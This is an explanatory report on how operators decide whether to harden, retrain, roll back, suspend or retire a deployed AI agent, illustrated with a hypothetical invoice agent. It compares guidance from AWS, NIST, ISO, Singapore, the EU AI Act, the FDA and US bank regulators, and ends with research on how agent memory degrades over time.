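# When to retire, retrain or harden a deployed AI agent

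## What is a deployed AI agent, and what can be changed after its release?

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools, memory and permissions so that it can carry out tasks with several steps. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as a database lookup, an email or a payment, and passes the results back to the model, which then picks the next step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that operate ordinary software, points out that a mistake in a chat often remains text, whereas the same mistake in a live system can delete a file or make an unintended transfer.

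An agent counts as deployed once an organisation relies on it for real work. The organisation that runs it for its own purposes is the operator (the term in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is "deployer"). The company that trains the model or sells the agent product is the developer. An operator eventually has to decide whether to leave its agent alone, add controls around it, change its model or shut it down, and there are no agreed criteria for that decision.

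Estimates of how many companies deploy agents vary widely with the companies surveyed. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), a survey of 204 business leaders at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, found that 53% were deploying agents in April and May 2026. By September KPMG's figure was 62%, but it may include pilots, because KPMG describes it both as deployment and as "building, testing, or deploying". In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of respondents from companies of that size were scaling agents, against 22% from smaller ones. The share is much lower across the whole US economy. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business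 function between November 2025 and January 2026, so the share using agents for this can't have been higher. About 117,000 businesses answered that survey, roughly one in ten of those asked.

### The parts of an invoice agent

A hypothetical manufacturer runs an agent to process 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Each invoice arrives by email as a PDF. The agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, looks up the matching purchase order, checks that the goods came in, and then either schedules the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk.

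The model processes the agent's inputs and selects its actions. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and only someone who holds the weights can change them. The manufacturer rents its model over the internet and has never seen the weights, so it cannot change them.

The instructions are text that the model receives at the start of every run, such as "match each invoice to a purchase order" and "send anything above €5,000 to a clerk". The finance team can rewrite them in an afternoon. The tools are the functions the model can call. In this case, one reads the mailbox, one searches purchase orders and one schedules payments. The manufacturer's programmers wrote the tools, but the accounting system they use belongs to a software supplier, which can change it on its own schedule.

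Memory holds notes that carry over from one run to the next, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills freight separately. The manufacturer can read and delete these notes. The agent adds to them as it works, so its memory changes without a new release.

Permissions, which the IT department grants, determine what the agent's account can do in the company's systems. They are easy to confuse with instructions. The model will probably follow an instruction never to edit a supplier's bank details, but if its account has no permission to edit them, it can't do so even if it fails to follow the instruction.

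Finally, guardrails are controls outside the model that block, limit or check its inputs or actions. For example, a few lines of code might reject any invoice number the company has already paid, or a second model might review each payment before it goes out. The manufacturer can add its own guardrails, but the developer controls any filters that the developer runs on the rented model.

Everything in this list except the model, together with the code that connects it all, makes up the harness.

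### Who can change what

Like the manufacturer, many teams can change nearly the whole harness or choose a different model, but cannot retrain the model they have. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). In 17 of the 20 case studies, the team used a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release. In the survey, 70% relied on off-the-shelf models steered through instructions, without tuning weights. The exact shares are not very reliable because the sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and is about a year old.

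Teams rely on instructions partly because they cannot always retrain the model, but Pan and colleagues report that teams also prefer instructions, in part because they carry over better to a new model and need fewer examples to get right. Some operators can retrain. Three of the 20 teams used open models, whose weights anyone can download, and one of those teams had trained its model further for infrastructure maintenance on graphics processors the company already owned. Some developers of closed models have also sold a limited form of retraining, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer keeps the weights.

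A developer that sells a finished agent can change both the model and the harness, which leaves the operator with less control. If the manufacturer had bought its invoice agent as a product, it might control little more than a settings page, the agent's permissions in the manufacturer's accounting system, and the off switch. The last two matter a lot because they usually let the operator limit what the agent can access or change, whoever supplied it.

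### One model, several harnesses

Because so much of an agent sits outside the model, managing an agent involves more than managing a model. *What is agent lifecycle management?* (McGrath and Downie, 2026), a guide from IBM, lists model versions and performance under model management, and adds prompts, tools, memory, access, audit trails and eventual shutdown under agent management. IBM sells agent management software and may have an interest in exaggerating the task, but the experimental evidence mostly supports its account, with a complication.

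Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models in each of five harnesses in a simulated retail bank. In the first, the bank's software looked up all the facts beforehand and the model made a single decision. In the second, the model called tools step by step with the bank's manual in view. The other three were variations on the second. In one, the model could reach the manual only through a search function; in another, it also had a long customer history to read; and in the last, a reviewer, which was another copy of the same model, had to approve each action. Huyut ran 156 cases for every combination of model and harness and scored them by what the agent did, not what it claimed to have done.

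Averaged over the four models, accuracy differed little between harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But one model's accuracy ranged from 82.1% with the search function to 93.6% with the reviewer, which moved it from last place among the four to first. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. The test of whether harness effects vary by model narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). All four models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning mode off, so stronger models may show a different pattern.

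The swings can be much larger with harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that one research-agent harness raised a model's compliance with such requests by 70 percentage points, while another left it at or slightly below the bare model's level.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models answering directly and through three harnesses. According to Huyut, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in measured safety in that study. But Gringras also found large effects for particular models, and effects in opposite directions cancel out in an average. An average over six models is therefore a poor guide to the one model and harness an operator runs, so the operator has to test that pairing itself.

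Some faults persisted in every harness Huyut tried. The bank's rules gave customers 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, and the agents kept miscounting the days. They got 67% to 71% of these cases right, whichever harness they used. The reviewer didn't help, presumably because it made the same mistake as the model it was checking. Huyut recommends having ordinary code count the days, so a weakness in the model can be fixed with an easy change to the harness.

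Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where its conditions arose. If the invoice agent pays a forged bill, the failure may have started with a permission that somebody set too broadly months earlier, even though it looks like bad judgement by the model.

### The remedies

The table lists what an operator or developer can do to an agent already in service. The speeds are rough estimates for the invoice agent, based on what each remedy involves. A bank with a slow approval process would need longer for most of the remedies.

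| Remedy | What it changes | Who can do it | How fast it acts | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden | Permissions, guardrails or limits in the instructions; the model stays the same | Operator, or developer of a finished product | Minutes to withdraw a permission, days to build and test a new check | Yes, easily |
| Repair memory or tools | Stored notes, or the code of a tool | Operator, or the tool's supplier | Hours to days once someone has found the fault | Yes, given a copy of the old state |
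| Roll back | Model or harness, returned to an earlier version | Operator for its own harness; for a rented model, only while the developer still offers the old version | Minutes to hours if the old version is ready to run | Yes |
| Model swap | The model, and often the instructions written around the old one | Operator or developer | Minutes to switch, weeks to test | Yes, while the old model is available |
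| Retrain | The model's weights | Whoever holds the weights | Weeks or months, including data and tests | Yes, by going back to the saved weights |
| Suspend | Whether the agent runs at all | Operator, or developer by cutting off service | Minutes | Yes; that is its purpose |
| Retire | Ends the service for good, removes access, keeps records | Operator | Minutes to switch off, weeks to hand over the work | Partly, if an archive and the model both survive |

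The last column applies only to the agent. Rolling back the invoice agent does not recover the payments it made last week, which is a reason to suspend it first when the fault involves money leaving the company.

Swapping the model is often harder than it looks. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions and tests to the behavior of one model, so a newer one can break a working agent. One team had to keep old models running alongside the new ones. An update can also disrupt work in progress. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes how the AI developer Anthropic updated a research agent whose runs were long enough for a new version to arrive partway through. Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one. The invoice agent's runs are short, so its operator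 could wait for the queue to empty before updating it.

Retiring an agent can be close to suspending it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services firm Concentrix advises companies to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and to archive its prompts, knowledge articles and guardrails in case they need it back quickly. The main difference is that a retired agent should have no accounts or keys left, while a suspended one may keep them for its return.

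### Three reasons to act

An operator may want a remedy because the agent does its task worse than before, has become more dangerous, or is no longer worth its cost. People call all three problems "failing" and then pick the wrong remedy.

Suppose the invoice agent used to book 100 of its 10,000 monthly invoices to the wrong account and now gets 300 wrong. A clerk can correct each booking, so the operator has time to find out what changed and choose between a repair, a rollback, a new model and, where possible, retraining.

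Now suppose the count stays at 100, but someone in IT has given the agent permission to edit suppliers' bank details. The agent is as accurate as before, yet a single forged invoice could now redirect every later payment to that supplier. The sensible first step is to remove the permission or suspend the agent, without waiting to estimate how likely the fraud is. Retraining the model to book invoices more accurately would not reduce the danger.

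Safety and usefulness can also conflict. An invoice agent that sends every invoice to a clerk will never pay a fraudster, but it is of no use to the company. Huyut therefore counted two kinds of failure separately: violations, where the agent did something forbidden, and over-refusals, where it failed to do something the rules required.

Cost can be a reason to retire an agent even if it works perfectly. Suppose the manufacturer spends €3,000 a month on maintaining and monitoring its agent, plus 10 cents per invoice in model fees. At 10,000 invoices a month, the total is €4,000, or 40 cents an invoice. Then most of its suppliers switch to structured electronic invoices, which ordinary accounting software can match without a model, and the agent is left with only 1,000 invoices a month. The total falls to €3,100, but the cost per invoice rises to €3.10. A cheaper model could save at most €100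 a month, so the manufacturer has to decide whether to retire the agent.

Many companies would struggle to make this calculation. Only 26% of the organisations in KPMG's spring survey could see the full running costs of their AI systems in real time. About 20% of the respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said operating costs had already constrained their use of AI.

A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. The reviewer in Huyut's bank cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without adding over-refusals, but the agent then used about 1.8 times as much input text. Developers charge by the amount of text, so if the invoice agent's fees rose in proportion, a reviewer would cost the manufacturer another €800 a month at the original volume. That expense would be worthwhile if the reviewer stopped one forged payment of €5,000, but not if the agent's permissions already made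 such a payment impossible.

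## What do guides, standards and laws say about these decisions?

Regulators, standards bodies and software companies have all published advice on managing AI systems after release, so the claim that operators lack agreed criteria needs checking. Advice that covers an agent's whole life may still be too vague for its operator to decide whether to retire, retrain or harden it. A usable rule has to specify what condition starts a review or a change (the trigger), how severe that condition must be (the threshold), what evidence must establish it, who decides, and by when.

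The manufacturer could write such a rule for its invoice agent. If a clerk's manual check of a random sample suggests that the agent books more than 200 of a month's 10,000 invoices to the wrong account, the head of accounts payable decides within five working days whether to repair the agent, roll it back or suspend it. Without a set number, the finance team would have to argue every month about whether there were too many wrong bookings, and the argument could run into the next quarter if there were no deadline.

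A document can either answer one of the five questions or tell the organisation to work out its own answer. The second approach is weaker, but an organisation that follows it will at least have written down an answer before the agent fails.

### Industry guides

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, publishes a guide for its customers called the Agentic AI Lens. One page, *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, divides an agent's life into five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated (due for shutdown, with no new connections allowed) and decommissioned. Each agent has a named owner, a subject-matter expert who answers for its behaviour, performance and eventual retirement. A registry records the owner, the current stage and the other systems that depend on the agent. The company running the agents reviews them every quarter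 to find ones it should retire.

AWS also recommends preparing two kinds of shutdown. An emergency switch revokes the agent's permissions and halts it at once. For a planned retirement, a largely automated runbook (a written procedure) first checks what depends on the agent, then removes its resources and permissions, updates the registry and notifies the dependent systems.

If the month-end accounts use the invoice agent's output, the dependency check should reveal that before the shutdown rather than at the end of the month. But the guide doesn't specify when to start the procedure. Each move between stages should have explicit criteria, which the manufacturer has to write. An agent that books 300 invoices wrongly could therefore stay in production or move to deprecated, depending on the manufacturer's criteria.

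A second page of the Lens, AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes*, is more specific about the evidence a company should use to decide whether to retire an agent, merge it with another or keep investing in it. It recommends looking at the agent's usage, cost and business value instead of asking the team that built it. At the fourth of the page's five maturity levels, automated tests block a new version if its accuracy or its rate of hallucination (made-up statements) is worse than a set threshold, and alarms trigger a rollback.

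AWS ties a specific trigger to a specific remedy but gives no values for the thresholds. Its approach is also designed to catch problems in new versions. If the invoice agent gets worse because suppliers have changed their invoice layouts, there is no new release for the tests to block, and rolling back to last month's version won't help.

AWS's *Focus area 5*, from a separate set of guidance, comes closest of these pages to matching evidence with remedies. It advises teams to use monitoring data to start retraining, prompt tuning or retirement, but it does not explain which data should lead to which remedy. In its example, a customer support agent's costs jump and the team responds by retuning the prompts and the rules for falling back on another model. That may be right for a support agent with overlong prompts, but it would help very little with the invoice agent whose volume fell to 1,000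 invoices a month, because model fees made up only €100 of its €3,100 bill.

Like IBM, Amazon sells software for building and managing agents. This may partly explain why its guides give more guidance on registries and pipelines than on when to stop paying for an agent.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents what companies actually provide, as opposed to what guides recommend. It contains 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agent products, drawn from public documents and from emails with developers who replied. The products include chat assistants that can use tools, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

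Of the 30 products, 20 have a documented way for the user to pause or stop the agent. Four run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. If the invoice agent ran on such a platform, suspending it over a suspicious payment might also shut down the agent that answers staff questions about holidays, so the finance team would hesitate to do it.

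Monitoring is weaker. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products give users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they hit a usage limit. Unless an operator of such a product kept its own records, it could adopt a good trigger and have no data to apply it to.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, which cover matters such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. For business platforms, 66% of these entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Guardrails on business platforms are often optional modules that the customer has to set up. The researchers point out that the resulting agent is a joint product of the platform and the customer, and that neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. That makes it hard to settle who should decide what to do when the agent fails.

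None of the 45 fields in the Index covers retirement or retraining, so the Index can't show whether developers have plans for either. The closest fields cover emergency stops, monitoring and known incidents. Another field records a product's first release and latest update, but none records when support ends.

An empty field in the AI Agent Index proves little about what a company does. The researchers wrote "none found" when they found nothing public, and "none" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% replied, and the developers of four products sent substantive comments, according to the Index's *Further Details*. A company may well show customers a retirement plan under contract without publishing it. The Index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and agents that do only one kind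 of work, so the manufacturer's invoice agent would be excluded on both counts. All its entries date from 31 December 2025 or earlier.

### Voluntary standards

The best-known American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Its items are short descriptions of what a well-run organisation has in place. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely, GOVERN 1.6 for an inventory of systems, and GOVERN 1.5 for periodic reviews at a frequency the organisation chooses.

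MANAGE 2.4 comes closer to a decision rule. It calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. These actions roughly correspond to replacing, suspending and retiring the system, but MANAGE 2.4 gives the same condition for all three. That condition is also very broad. An invoice agent isn't intended to book anything to the wrong account, so both the usual 100 errors a month and the new 300 meet it.

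The framework explicitly lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST's accompanying playbook offers suggestions for each item, which NIST describes as voluntary and not a checklist. NIST is now revising the framework. A separate report, NIST AI 800-4, covers the practical difficulties of monitoring.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards bodies, has more force because an organisation can pay an auditor to certify that it complies. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI as a whole. The organisation has to decide what to monitor and how, assign responsibilities, hold internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals, and correct failures to meet the requirements. One control in the standard's annex is to document how each system will be run, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates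 and support.

A certificate therefore shows a customer that the organisation has a process for noticing and correcting problems, but not how many errors it would allow before suspending an agent. An auditor could certify both a company that suspends an agent after 200 errors and one that waits until 2,000, provided that each followed its own procedures.

ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, describes the engineering work over an AI system's life, from the first idea to disposal. It adapts older standards for ordinary software and adds some processes specific to AI, such as continuous validation, which is repeatedly checking that a system still performs acceptably as its data change. It lists the manufacturer's tasks but leaves the acceptable error rate to whoever carries them out.

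Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework gives examples of conditions that should raise an alert, such as an agent trying to access something without authorisation or repeating tool calls too often within a set time. It also recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may justify halting the agent until a person has looked at it, and a severe malfunction may justify terminating the agent immediately.

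That grading is useful because it links the speed of the response to the seriousness of the event, which the NIST and ISO texts mostly leave open. It works best for sudden, visible events. If the invoice agent tried to edit a supplier's bank details without permission, an alert could stop it within seconds. A slow rise in wrong bookings might not set off any of the example alerts, because each booking looks like normal work. The operator also still has to choose how many repeated calls are too many.

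### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can legally require an operator to stop using an agent, but only if the agent counts as high-risk. That category covers AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI used for a list of sensitive purposes, including hiring, assessing students, scoring individuals' credit and running critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the duties described here would not apply to the invoice agent, though they would apply if the manufacturer used another agent to rank job applicants.

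The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act sets out the operator's main duty, which is to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions for use. If the operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. The rule is unusually direct, but the operator has to judge for itself what counts as sufficient reason. The article also doesn't help it decide what to do with an agent that has merely become expensive or makes harmless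 but annoying mistakes.

The "provider" in the Act is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A manufacturer that built its own hiring agent around a rented model would normally be both the agent's provider and its operator, with the duties of both. This may surprise companies that consider the model's developer responsible.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The Act gives no test for choosing between these. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance over its lifetime, which should supply the evidence for that choice. The provider writes the plan in proportion to the system's risks, so the quality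 of the evidence depends heavily on the quality of the plan.

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident. Serious incidents include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of legal protections for fundamental rights. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate without delay, but Article 73 sets no deadline for finishing a repair. A deadline for the remedy applies only if an authority has examined the system and found that it breaks the Act. Under Article 79(2), the authority then orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at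 most 15 working days.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a high-risk agent, suspending it and saving its current state is therefore a safer first step than rewriting its instructions or switching models to see whether the problem goes away.

The Act also requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the Act's requirements) if a remedy counts as a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. An operator that substantially modifies somebody else's system takes on the provider's duties.

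Retraining a hiring agent or giving it a new model could easily meet this definition, but removing one of its permissions usually would not. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified and documented in advance, which gives providers a reason to plan retraining before they need it. It's less clear how the definition applies when a developer updates a model that a provider rents for its agent, since the agent's behaviour may change considerably without the provider doing anything.

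A high-risk system already on the market or in service when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. An operator with an old hiring agent could therefore have a legal reason not to replace its model, even with a safer one.

### Medical devices and bank models

Two fields have had longer to work out how to change a model that people already rely on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, such as programs that look for bleeding in brain scans. A manufacturer that significantly changes its software normally has to send the agency a new submission. Since models can improve with every batch of new data, this could mean a new submission for each round of retraining.

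In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers submit together with an AI-enabled medical device. A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

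The protocol includes acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer fixes before it sees the results. A plan for the brain scan program might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, but release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of bleeds in a set of test scans and does no worse on images from the old scanners. The 95% figure is invented, but a real plan needs criteria of this kind.

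The manufacturer of the invoice agent could borrow the idea without anyone's permission. It could list the changes the finance team may make on its own, such as moving to a newer version of the same model, and state which tests a new version has to pass. Any other change would need a new decision by the agent's owner. The team then wouldn't have to decide what counts as success when it is most eager to release something.

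The FDA's approach depends on conditions that many operators of agents don't have. The device manufacturer controls its model and can wait until an update passes. The invoice agent's operator rents its model, and the developer may withdraw the old version before the new one has passed the operator's tests. Once specialists have agreed on whether a scan shows a bleed, the device's reading is either right or wrong, but an agent can reach a correct payment by several routes, some of them unsafe. A change plan covers improvements that the manufacturer already has in mind, while withdrawing a device that has started to fail falls under separate rules on corrections and recalls.

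US banks have used statistical models for decades to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaces the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which writers on AI governance still often cite. The OCC issued a parallel notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to national banks.

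In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because the technology is novel and changing quickly. The guidance would therefore cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not a customer agent like those in Huyut's simulation. The regulators add that a bank should still use its general risk management to determine the controls for excluded tools. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, although a bank can still face action if managing its models badly leads to unsafe practices.

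For those models, the Federal Reserve describes a process in which the bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the results stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. It may also apply an overlay, which is a correction that people add to a model's output. This resembles hardening an agent because the model itself stays the same. Independent experts with enough standing to force a change should challenge the model throughout its life, including when the bank has bought it from a vendor and cannot see how it works.

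The firmest rule in the old guidance, SR 11-7, was that banks should review each model at least once a year. The new text leaves the timing more to each bank, and lets it vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often the model changes. The law firm Davis Polk describes the revised approach as more principles-based.

Comparing a model's outputs with outcomes works only partly for agents. A bank that predicts 2% of loans will default can count the defaults a few years later. The manufacturer will learn about a duplicate payment if it reconciles its accounts, but an invoice booked to the wrong account may go unnoticed unless somebody looks. Recalibration has no real equivalent for a rented language model. Keeping an inventory, challenging models independently and monitoring vendors' models all transfer well, because none of these practices depends on the kind of model.

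### The documents compared

In the table, "own" means that the document leaves the answer to the organisation.

| Document | Trigger | Threshold | Evidence | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's guides | Worse test results for a new version; otherwise own | Own | Test results, use, cost and business value | Named owner and approvers | Quarterly review; none for acting |
| NIST's framework | Results inconsistent with intended use | Own | Own | Own | Own review schedule |
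| ISO/IEC 42001 and 5338 | Failure to meet requirements | Own | Own | Own | Own review schedule |
| Singapore's framework | Examples, such as attempts at unauthorised access | Own | Logs and alerts | Own | Depends on the alert; no fixed time |
| EU AI Act, operators of high-risk systems | Possible danger to health, safety or rights | "Reason to consider", no number | Monitoring under the provider's instructions | Operator | Report without undue delay and suspend |
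| EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Breach of the Act's requirements, or a serious incident | "Reason to consider" for a breach; probable causation for an incident | Provider's monitoring plan | Provider | Correct immediately, or within 15 working days at most if an authority orders it; report incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| FDA change plans | Planned changes that the FDA has authorised | Manufacturer's, in the authorised plan | Tests in the authorised plan | FDA for the plan, manufacturer for each update | None |
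| Federal Reserve's guidance (agents excluded) | Meaningful deviation from expected performance | Own | Outputs compared with real outcomes | Own | Own |

No row gives a numerical threshold that an operator could copy. An operator can find established advice on keeping an inventory, naming an owner, reviewing agents and shutting them down safely, but much less on how to decide whether this month's results justify a repair, a new model or retirement.

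Leaving the number open makes sense because a universal threshold would be too strict for some agents and too loose for others. A 2% error rate may be tolerable when an agent chooses an account for a booking but disastrous when it chooses where to send the money. The Federal Reserve similarly says that the same model can carry different risks at different banks.

But an organisation that sets its own threshold can also choose not to set one, or raise it after a month of poor results. The FDA's arrangement handles this better than the others because the manufacturer proposes the criteria and someone outside the company reviews them before they are applied. An operator without a regulator could ask its internal auditors or a major customer to review its criteria in advance.

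Lugo and Davis (2026) found much the same gap in military purchasing by a different method. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, they took two invented programs through the planning stage of the US Defense Department's process for buying software. One was an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator, and the other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they checked whether the official documents gave a program office explicit, partial or no guidance on five concerns.

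For the targeting system, only testing was rated "explicit". The other four concerns, including management after release, were rated "partial". The documents provided for monitoring contracts, rollback and performance standards for new versions, but they did not specify how to detect drift or how much decline should lead to retraining or a new authorisation. The same process was generally adequate for the flight planner, whose rules change only when someone changes them. The problem therefore seems to come from applying ordinary software procedures to a system whose performance can decline even when no one changes it.

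One person assigned all the ratings and neither program exists, so the result is an informed reading of the rules. It doesn't measure what program offices do. The targeting system also wasn't a language-model agent. Lugo and Davis recommend that every AI program's support plan define triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorisation. The program office would then have to write these triggers during planning, before anyone depended on the system.

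## Why does an agent get worse or more dangerous after release?

An agent can get worse or more dangerous after release even if the developer never changes the weights of its language model. For example, while an agent processes invoices over a year, its memory fills up, people edit its instructions and permissions, and the suppliers and software it deals with change. This is usually called drift, meaning any change over time in an agent's behaviour or in the conditions it works under.

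Choosing a remedy for drift requires knowing its cause, because different faults can produce the same symptom. If the invoice agent starts leaving the clerks with a pile of unmatched invoices, its notes may have become garbled and need repair. But the accounting software may instead have started to report totals without tax, in which case the notes are fine and somebody has to repair the tool that reads the totals.

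### Memory that ages

Memory is the part of an agent that changes most easily without anyone deciding to change it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with a test called AgingBench, which uses generated histories of a user talking to an assistant over 50 to 200 sessions. Early on, the user mentions a fact, such as a library membership number. Later sessions include other people's library numbers, facts that change several times, and a lot of ordinary conversation. At fixed points, the researchers ask the assistant for the facts and compare its replies with an answer key.

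The histories cover six scenarios, including a researcher's reading, a user's budget and diet, and a project manager's record of decisions. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with six models from the GPT and Claude families. Some of the systems store every passage of conversation and search it when asked a question. Others keep a summary or a notebook, which the model updates as it goes and reads in full. The rest have a model pick out individual facts, store each one separately and search them. Most of the results come from 50-session histories and compare session 8, by which time the user has mentioned all the basic facts, with session 50.

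Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of aging. Compression aging happens when an agent shortens its memory and drops something it will need later. Suppose the invoice agent notes in January that one supplier bills freight on a second invoice with the same order number. The agent rewrites its notes every week to keep them under a length limit, and by March it has shortened this one to "sends several documents". In April the agent mistakes a freight invoice for a duplicate, and the supplier doesn't get paid.

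One such loss began when a user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4 and the agent added it to a running summary. The brand was 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 and 93% by session 30. The summary then outgrew its word limit, the software cut off the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone. In another run, the model deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and left five.

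With interference aging, the fact is still in memory and hasn't changed, but similar entries crowd it out of the search results. After a year, the invoice agent might hold freight notes on 60 suppliers. When it searches for one supplier's rule, the search returns ten notes that don't include the right one, and the agent follows another supplier's rule.

Revision aging affects facts that change. For example, a supplier shortens its payment terms from 60 days to 30. The agent adds a note with the new terms but keeps the old note, finds the old one when the next invoice comes in, and pays a month late.

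Maintenance aging comes from work that people do on the agent, such as moving its memory or replacing its model. For example, the IT department might assign a new model to rewrite the notes, and that model might drop the freight rules in its first weekly rewrite. The wrong decisions would then appear over the following weeks, when nobody is thinking about the switch. Zhu and colleagues tested one such change by having a different model take over writing the memory at session 30 while the original model kept answering the questions.

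The table shows the losses for six of the ten systems, first with GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, and then with the newer GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Compression: facts no longer in memory | Interference: fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Revision: changed facts answered with an old version | Maintenance: extra facts lost after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (stores and searches every passage) | 0% / 0% | 37 / 37 points | 57% / 54% | 0 / 0 points |
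| MemoryOS (stores pages, topic summaries and a user profile) | 0% / 0% | 35 / 22 points | 87% / 85% | 0 / 0 points |
| SimpleMem (stores extracted facts) | 8% / 0% | 29 / 11 points | 43% / 9% | 0 / 0 points |
| Self-managed (notebook that the model edits) | 76% / 9% | 17 / 3 points | 50% / 6% | −21 / 18 points |
| Summarize (summary rewritten every session) | 88% / 56% | 15 / 21 points | 56% / 13% | −3 / 24 points |
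| Consolidating (latest session in full, older ones summarised) | 88% / 97% | 16 / 17 points | 19% / 4% | 7 / −1 points |

A negative maintenance figure means that more facts survived with the switch than without it. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, the share of facts that survived was 21 percentage points higher than without the switch, and it was 18 points lower when the switch went the other way. These figures are averages over 18 histories, and results varied widely between them. The 24-point loss for Summarize, for example, has a standard deviation of 50 points.

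Upgrades can do damage as well as downgrades, as the Claude results show. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from the older Haiku 4.5, the memory lost an additional 64 points of its facts. Haiku 5.5 also lost more than Haiku 4.5 when each kept this kind of memory from the start (88% against 30%), so the damage seems to come from how the newer model summarises. An operator that chose the newer model for its better general test scores would have had no warning of this loss.

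No system had the smallest loss in all four categories. A system that keeps everything loses nothing to compression, but its store fills with old versions of facts and entries that look alike. A system that rewrites its memory removes old versions but also loses facts that never changed. This trade-off is much milder for some combinations of memory system and model than the researchers' summary suggests. With Haiku 5.5, SimpleMem lost none of the facts, fell 4 points because of interference and gave an old version for 6% of the changed facts. But SimpleMem is expensive. The same set of runs with GPT-6 Luna cost at least $8.50 in model fees with SimpleMem and $1.30 with Naive RAG.

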